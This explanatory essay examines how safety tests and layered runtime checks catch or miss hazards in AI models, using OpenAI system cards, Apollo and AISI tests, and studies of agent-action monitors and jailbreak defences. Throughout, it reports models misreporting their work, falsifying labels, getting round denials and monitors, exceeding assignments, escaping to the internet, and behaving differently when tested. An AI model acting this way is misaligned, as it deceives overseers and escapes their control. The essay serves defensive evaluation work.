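Unlike filtering and safety training, a test doesn't change the model, so it prevents harm only if the developer acts on a bad result. A test is a release gate when a bad result leads the developer to repair the model, limit who can use it or hold it back.

A gate has two parts in series, because the test must reveal the hazard and the developer must then act on the result. If the test reveals a hazard with probability d, and the developer responds effectively with probability a, the gate's miss rate is

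1 − d × a

If a test reveals 90% of hazards, the gate misses 10% when the developer always responds to what the test finds and 55% when the developer responds half the time. If the developer files the results without acting on them, the gate misses every hazard.

Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a bad test result. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

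### What a clean result rules out

A single failure proves that a model can fail, but a run of passes only limits how often it does. Suppose a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

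| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance that this many tests would reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

A model with a one-in-a-million failure would therefore pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time. Failures that rare matter for a widely used model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each made one request a week, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 500 times a week, and a failure at the 0.03% limit 150,000 times. Actual rates for milder problems can be near that limit. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs.

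OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that shows how easily a small sample can miss rare failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of Astra with only 100 runs would have found no falsified labels 84% of the time.

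The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. In Apollo's results, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. This puts an upper limit of about 0.015% on the failure rate, but only for prompts with the explanation, since the rate without it was at least ten times higher.

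The limit also depends on how well the grader recognises a failure. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour. It gave none the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor were perfect, this result would put the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour at about one task in 18,000. If it caught only half of the cases, the limit would double to about one in 9,000.

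Developers can learn more from each test by choosing hard cases. If a model is a thousand times more likely to fail on the chosen cases than in ordinary use, passing 10,000 of them is as informative as passing ten million ordinary tests. But this multiplier is hard to know. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the prompts for measuring social bias are meant to be ten times harder than normal traffic, so OpenAI divides the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate in use. Any error in that factor causes a proportional error in the estimate. For a kind of failure that nobody thought to include, the multiplier is zero, so passing the tests provides no evidence about it.

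### Repair and retest

A developer whose model fails will usually repair it and try again, which gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each time, and every repair leaves it unsafe but the results are independent. The chance of at least one pass in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying.

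Real repairs sometimes work. If a repair fixes the model with probability r, a fixed model always passes, and the developer keeps going until something passes, then a model that starts out unsafe is still unsafe on release with probability

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − r))

| Chance that each repair works | Chance that the released model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
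| 0% | 100% |

The same test is therefore a good gate for a developer who understands the fault but a poor one for a developer who is guessing. Even this may be too optimistic, because a repair aimed at the cases the model failed can make a pass more likely each time without making the model safer elsewhere.

Developers can compensate for repeated attempts by counting them and tightening the standard. Keeping an unsafe model's overall chance of a lucky pass near 5% over ten tries requires a chance of about 0.5% on each try. Developers can also hold back a second set of cases for models that pass the first. If an unsafe model has an independent 5% chance of passing each set, its chance of passing both is 0.25% on a single try and about 2.5% over ten tries. The second set loses this value once developers start using its results to guide repairs.

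OpenAI hoped to train GPT-6.1's base model further for use in later models. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes its system card, which puts it level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but reports that it more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. Honesty about its own work was one of the two weaknesses that had stopped GPT-6.1. A smaller lapse of the same kind may be acceptable, but the developer needs to set the threshold before seeing the result, because competitive pressure gives it a reason to lower it afterwards.

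### When training and testing use similar cases

The parallel formula treats safety training and evaluation as separate layers, but developers often build both from similar cases. The GPT-5.2 update reports that the models made almost no errors on two tests of resistance to prompt injection. Both tests used held-back portions of the training data, and OpenAI warns that the results don't represent the models' ability to cope with new attacks.

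Suppose safety training misses 20% of hazards and the evaluation misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. But if the evaluation covers only the kinds of case used in training, it can't detect the hazards that training missed. All 20% then get past both, so the evaluation adds no protection, though its results may look excellent.

A repaired model can pass a test and still have the fault the test was meant to detect. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The repaired models could pass the standard test of eight open questions, such as how to make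 money quickly, but they still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the original coding data, even after all 10,000 examples.

The researchers also mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training and measured the effect of asking for the answer as a Python string, a way of storing text in code.

| Share of insecure code in the mix | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code-style prompt |
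|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue could be an everyday subject. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers. With 100 answers to each of eight questions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. But when Dubiński and colleagues changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

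These experiments were small and artificial, and the good examples often removed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduced it on prompts with cues. However, the effect has also appeared in work closer to real development. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had been further trained on human feedback. Dubiński and colleagues also tested telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, a remedy Anthropic has used in training its own models. In their tests, this also left some misalignment.

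Chat training and chat tests miss some of the same failures, which matters more as models increasingly work as agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, a model reads a short story about an AI that is due for replacement and could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it would do so. A real agent would instead receive lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, with the replacement mentioned in one email. Nobody would tell it that it could copy itself, and it would act through tools instead of answering yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary.

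*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared what six leading models wrote with what they did through software tools, and found that safe text didn't reliably mean safe tool use. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers an explanation. Its experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in several settings, including a simulated drone and a customer database. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on familiar tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, so an agent can learn how to do a new task without learning how to do it safely.

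Tests written after training avoid the most direct overlap with it. OpenAI made two of these for GPT-6 Astra, both about agents that meet a barrier while working. In one, a second model has just rejected the agent's request to run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection 5% of the time, and Astra never did. In the other, the software gives a warning or denies access. Sol looked for a way round this 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra. The improvement is good evidence that Astra's training carried over to new cases. The second test was useful because it found attempts by Astra to get round a barrier, which the first had not.

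Even a new test covers only part of a behaviour. Two tests of whether agents exceed their assignment gave different results for Astra. In the first, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assignment. Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Astra in its own simulation of hard hacking exercises, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the assignment, such as trying to slip harmful code into another project, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). With clearer instructions against using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

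### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Developers measure this by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra made such remarks in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports still more signs that the model recognises tests.

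If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only the other half provide information, so 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, rather than 0.03%. If the model recognises every test, the result puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

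Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

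Success seemed to depend on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack to ignore. The matches between test and real cases were approximate, and six models are a small sample. But as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank models even though its absolute rates were wrong.

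One remedy is to build tests from real work. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra also remarked that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have explained the improvement. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model made such a remark, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that recognising the tests explains the difference, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI warns elsewhere that this kind of reasoning may not remain visible.

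Another remedy is to search for failures actively. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to alter tasks and adapt to a model's responses. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. Because the auditor chooses each case in response to the last, the results don't give a failure rate, and the rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds nothing. But the failures it finds can be turned into fixed tests. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines also call for tracking how often models recognise tests and for setting levels that block further progress.

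### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI ran several checks on the flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it in April 2025, and none of them stopped the release. OpenAI's own account gives enough detail to work out why.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | Did not block the launch |
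| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt something was slightly off |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

For some time, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

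The company then had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched because of positive signals from trial users, and later called this the wrong decision. After the launch, it first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The automated tests and safety evaluations both had a miss rate close to 1 for this fault, since neither was designed to measure it. Their misses count as one missing test because they weren't independent. If four independent checks each missed 20% of faults, all four would miss about one fault in 625, but that calculation doesn't apply here.

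The user trial had a different weakness. Its verdict on the update depended partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward had used in training. If people tend to reward flattery, training will produce more of it, and the update will score better in the trial as a result. This made the trial worse than a check that misses the fault, because its results became the argument for release. Training and testing overlapped again, this time in their measure of success instead of their cases.

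The expert testers partly detected the problem, but their doubts could not stop the launch. In the gate formula, their d was above zero but a was zero. The failure happened mainly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule for acting on a warning without numbers behind it. Adding the test alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI at the time used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

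OpenAI's changes address both causes. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the trial results look good. Finally, it planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would try some models and give direct feedback.

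It is harder to say how much power to give to the experts' doubts, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happens often, giving every tester a veto would block many good models, just as a veto blocks many harmless requests. Unease could instead trigger a closer look, which in this case might have led someone to measure flattery before the launch.

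### OpenAI's staged reviews

By late 2026 OpenAI had added gates earlier in the process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who or what the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, meaning closed test environments, with no live internet during training | Containment and monitoring |
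| Internal deployment | Employees, and through them more of the internet, internal messages and code | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations more broadly | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Early on, OpenAI relies mainly on restricting what the model can reach, because that is when alignment is least certain. As it loosens those restrictions, it needs more evidence that the model will behave well. Each review assesses whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

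A review before public release comes too late for harm that happens during development. Two incidents in 2026 involved models that were still far from any release decision. In July, OpenAI agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident centered on hard hacking exercises that OpenAI uses for testing. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

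OpenAI therefore put gates in front of earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that runs an AI agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. The system that enforces this can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the system fails, it refuses all requests, so a breakdown causes a false alarm instead of a miss.

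Releasing a model in stages can also reveal failures that tests miss. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but is almost certain to occur during a million tasks of internal use. Internal use exposes fewer people to the failure than a public release would, but the damage may still be serious because employees' agents can reach sensitive systems. Monitoring determines whether anyone notices the failure. OpenAI cautions that its researchers use models differently from the public, so findings from internal use may not apply after release.

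The number of reviews matters less than whether each has new evidence. Three reviews that each miss 20% of unsafe models will together let 0.8% through if their misses are independent, but could let through as many as 20% if they all rely on the same test results. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may also review a decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. More reviewers make it more likely that someone acts on a bad result, but they can't replace a test that nobody ran. A second committee might have given more weight to the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but it would still have had no measurement of sycophancy.

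## Do runtime checks on agent actions fail together?

An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often check each action before it runs. Some checks are fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the action. Others are language models that judge the action. Developers who stack several checks usually assume that the checks miss dangerous actions independently. If so, multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks gives the rate at which all of them miss. Yang tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* and found that multiplying works fairly well for rules paired with a model but badly for two models.

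### How Yang tested the checks

Yang gathered verdicts on 1,119 proposed actions, such as system commands and database queries. According to their labels, a check should block 560 of them, allow 379 and attach a warning to 180. The miss rates below are shares of the 560 dangerous actions.

The rules come from an open-source program described in Yang's *AgentTrust* (2026). Each of the 174 rules looks for a text pattern. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, although the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5.

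The models saw only the action. Yang hid each action's human-written description because the descriptions for 126 of the dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger. In a side test, a DeepSeek model missed 7 of 87 dangerous actions without the description and none with it.

Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, so the results don't show how the checks would perform against an attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured a different stack under deliberate attack.

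Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Yang had no human reviewers, so it was unclear whether a referral should count as a catch. The study therefore reports every result under a lenient count, which treats referrals as catches, and a strict count, which treats them as misses.

### Two pairs compared

The main contrast, under the lenient count, is between two pairs with similar separate miss rates:

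| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of those and Haiku caught 30, even though Haiku was the more accurate check overall.

Yang converts results like these into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent checks each missed a share g of hazards, all of them would miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the actual joint miss rate and solving for n gives

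equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the pair counts as −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32 layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, which gives −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06 layers. This is slightly above 2 because the pair missed slightly fewer actions than expected from multiplying their miss rates.

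Two checks can score well above 1 even if the weaker one adds nothing, so their score should be compared with the lowest value possible for that pair, which Yang calls the floor. The score is at the floor when the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses. The floor is 1 when the two miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. With miss rates of 5% and 53%, it is 1.65, so a score of 1.7 would be little evidence of independence.

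| Pair | Count | Equivalent layers | Floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | Strict | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Two models | Strict | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and a model | Lenient | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.06 to 1.36 |
| Two models | Lenient | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

Under the strict count, all four models together were equivalent to 1.65 layers and missed 19 dangerous actions. The rules combined with any one model missed between 7 and 14.

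The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with each Anthropic model fixed to a known version. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient count, mostly because the repeat used Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5. But under the strict count, the rule pairs were still worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers and the model pairs 1.20 to 1.37. The difference between them was much more stable than the miss rates for single checks.

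This is good evidence that the rules overlap less with the models than the models do with one another, but it doesn't prove that the rules and models are independent. Before collecting the final data, Yang decided to count two checks as independent only if a miss by one no more than doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four rule pairs met this standard, and three had too little data to meet it even with no correlation. All four met a looser standard based on φ, but two models whose misses were clearly related also met it, so Yang rejected it as uninformative.

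### What rules and models can each detect

A fixed rule works when the danger is visible in the text, as in a command that deletes every file on a computer. It can't help when the same text may be safe or dangerous. An engineer might read a stored password to repair a fault, and a thief might use an identical command to steal it. Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (2026) argues that no pattern can separate such cases, because one that catches the theft also blocks the repair. A language model can weigh other clues, such as where the data is going.

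The difference was largest on a set of 189 actions, many involving cloud services, that the rules did not cover well. The rules gave the correct verdict on 48% of them, while three strong models were correct on 84% to 85%.

In the later study, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in this collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. But Yang had used one of those two for tuning and had added rules when cases in the other exposed gaps. The low overall miss rate of 13.4% is therefore weak evidence of how the rules would do in a new setting.

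A check's independence is useful only if the check is also reasonably good at the task. A rules-and-model pair beat a pair of models in all 12 comparisons under the strict count on the collection where Yang had patched the rules, but in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar collection.

Yang also ran the rules and three models on 558 risky scripts from another research team. Under the strict count, the rules missed 77% and the models missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, the pairs combining the rules with a model scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 in the main data. The pairs of models scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the models' misses than the models' misses did with each other, but multiplying the individual miss rates would have badly underestimated the joint miss rate.

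The rules in this stack act as a veto, but some systems use rules that allow actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let some of a coding agent's actions through immediately and a model checks the rest. This is a form of escalation, so a hazard that a rule wrongly allows never reaches the model. Anthropic therefore suspends users' broadest rules, such as one that permits any Python script, while the system is on.

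Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

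More rules also mean more false alarms. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), eight models compared agents' actions with written policies. They caught 85% to 90% of hazards, with false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7%. But with 23 policies in force, they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to added protection

To find out what a check adds, Yang took three of the four models and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but the extra check caught. The table gives the total across the four possible sets of three models, under the strict count.

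| Check added to three models | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules plus a pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth model | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules cut the rule set's misses by 20% but did not reduce the stack's misses. Most of their effect was on the unfamiliar collection, where they caught 15 more actions, but every model had already caught all of them. The list of 50 patterns was a very poor check, yet it stopped a few actions that the models had missed.

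This was only one rule pack, and nearly all its new catches came from one collection, so other packs might do better. A developer who tested the rules alone would have seen a clear improvement, but the result shows that a more accurate check does not always make the stack safer.

The equivalent-layer number can fall even when a pair of checks performs no worse. On the unfamiliar collection, adding the cloud rules lowered the number from 2.05 to 1.88 for the rules paired with Opus, although the pair missed the same single action before and after. The number fell because the rules alone missed fewer actions, which lowered the joint miss rate expected if the two checks were independent. The number is useful for judging overlap, but a developer choosing between stacks should compare their joint miss rates.

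### Models from different companies

Using models from different companies made little difference. Under the strict count, pairs of Anthropic models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. This gap may not come from the change of company, because Yang collected GPT-5.5's verdicts in larger batches and had no record of the model's exact version.

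The DeepSeek model provided a cleaner test because its version was recorded for every answer. Its pairs with the other four models were each worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. The lowest figure was with GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. Its pair with the rules was worth 1.83 layers. Models also shared many errors on another task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). By a different measure, the nine models in that study were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

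It isn't clear how much of this overlap comes from case difficulty. Yang estimated how hard each action was from the number of other checks that missed it. Difficulty explained from 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang counted referrals and which checks the estimate used. Because the estimate of difficulty is rough, the remainder doesn't prove that the checks share a flaw.

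Yang also tested whether commands disguised in encoded or indirect form might fool several models at once. Pairs of models missed these commands together less often than they missed other dangerous actions, but the counts were small, with at most three such joint misses for any pair.

### When a check refers an action to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other check. As a result, the choice between the lenient and strict counts changed several findings:

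| Finding | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation (φ) with the other models | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a model clearly beat two models | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra catches when it joins the other three models | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in its pairs with other models | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

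Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, though some only became weaker or stronger. The largest change was to GPT-5.5's own record. Under the lenient count it looked far more accurate than any other check, but under the strict count it was only slightly better than Opus.

The two counts are the extremes of a range. If a human approves a share h of the dangerous actions that a check refers, then

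miss rate = share let through + share referred × h

The lenient count assumes that h is 0, and the strict count assumes that it is 1. Studies of people who review agents' actions suggest that the true value is often well above 0.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to approve or reject an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, which describes only the next step, the participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

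Other participants saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and they approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. The rate was 24.2% with an interface that used the same facts to explain what the action would do, though the difference could be due to chance. People who had more information also approved slightly fewer safe requests.

Reviewers did much worse in a larger study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers approved the command 86.4% of the time. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

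Applying these approval rates to GPT-5.5's referrals gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions approved | GPT-5.5's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer (lenient count) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 24.2% | 3.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55% | 6.0% |
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 8.7% |
| Reviewer who approves everything (strict count) | 100% | 9.8% |

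These reviewers saw different actions from those in Yang's study, and a referral with a warning might get closer attention. Still, a developer who counts every referral as a catch could estimate a miss rate several times too low.

People can become less reliable reviewers as they receive more referrals. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. Referring 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring every action let through 57%. The exact figures depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, but they show how extra referrals can make a system less safe.

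Rules that users write can also refer decisions back to the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent later carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. These participants blocked less of the agent's overreach than people who had no rules and reviewed every action.

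Anthropic's study also shows how little its human testers would have added to its automated check. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Giving them a veto alongside the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. By Yang's formula, the pair is worth 1.92 equivalent layers, just above the minimum of 1.88 for two checks with such unequal miss rates, so a score near 2 is little evidence here that the checks are independent.

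## What happens when a seven-layer stack is assembled

Yang's checks only read an agent's proposed action, so adding one could not change the others' input. Some checks on chatbots also rewrite the user's prompt or add instructions for the model, which can affect every later layer. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed measured this effect in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). They tested seven checks separately, then together as a stack. The stack refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests predicted. Without its strongest layer, it also let more attacks through than predicted.

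### The seven checks

The stack protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Of the two, Llama 2 is much readier to refuse harmful requests.

The tests used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each on a different subject, and 100 harmless requests written to match them. An adaptive attacker, which adjusts to the defences it faces, tried to get a harmful reply on every subject. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times with different random choices, and a separate AI model judged whether the replies were harmful. The table gives the results for Vicuna with one check at a time.

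| Check | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks unusual patterns of tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm early in the model's internal processing | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same about halfway through | 73% | 26% |
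| Guard model | Judges prompts and replies with a separate language model | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds text that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies | 65% | 20% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five checks made no clear difference. The 75% figures aren't evidence that a check helped the attacker, because the attacker had more time against protected models than against the unprotected one.

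These results are specific to this attack. The likelihood filter stopped none of this attacker's prompts but stopped every prompt from another kind of attack. Because the guard dominated the results, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it.

### Three meanings of failing together

The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Are two checks weak on the same subjects when an attacker faces each one alone?
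- Do they miss the same prompt when both receive it?
- How often does the whole stack fail when an attacker targets it directly?

A hypothetical example shows why they need separate answers. Suppose an attacker faces check A alone and gets past it on six of ten subjects, then faces check B alone and gets past it on the same six. Across subjects, the two checks' failures are perfectly correlated (φ = 1).

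But the attacker used different wording each time, so there are twelve successful prompts. Suppose A and B each catch the six that get past the other. Every prompt then gets past exactly one check, so φ is −1.

We would expect a stack of A and B to fail on six of the ten subjects if we went by the subjects each check failed on, but never to fail if we went by the prompts. An attacker who faces both checks at once will look for new wording that beats them both, and might find it for four subjects, a number we could not have learned from either of the earlier tests.

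### Weakness on the same subjects

On Vicuna, φ by subject was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs of checks that did not include the guard. These values may not mean that the checks share weaknesses, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that repeated attacks on Vicuna with no checks in place succeeded on much the same subjects each time, with an average φ of 0.62.

The baseline was measured with no checks in place, so a flaw shared by two checks cannot explain it. The highest pair, the two probes, exceeded it by only 0.03, and the three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair was distinguishable from it. The checks were far from independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair shares a flaw.

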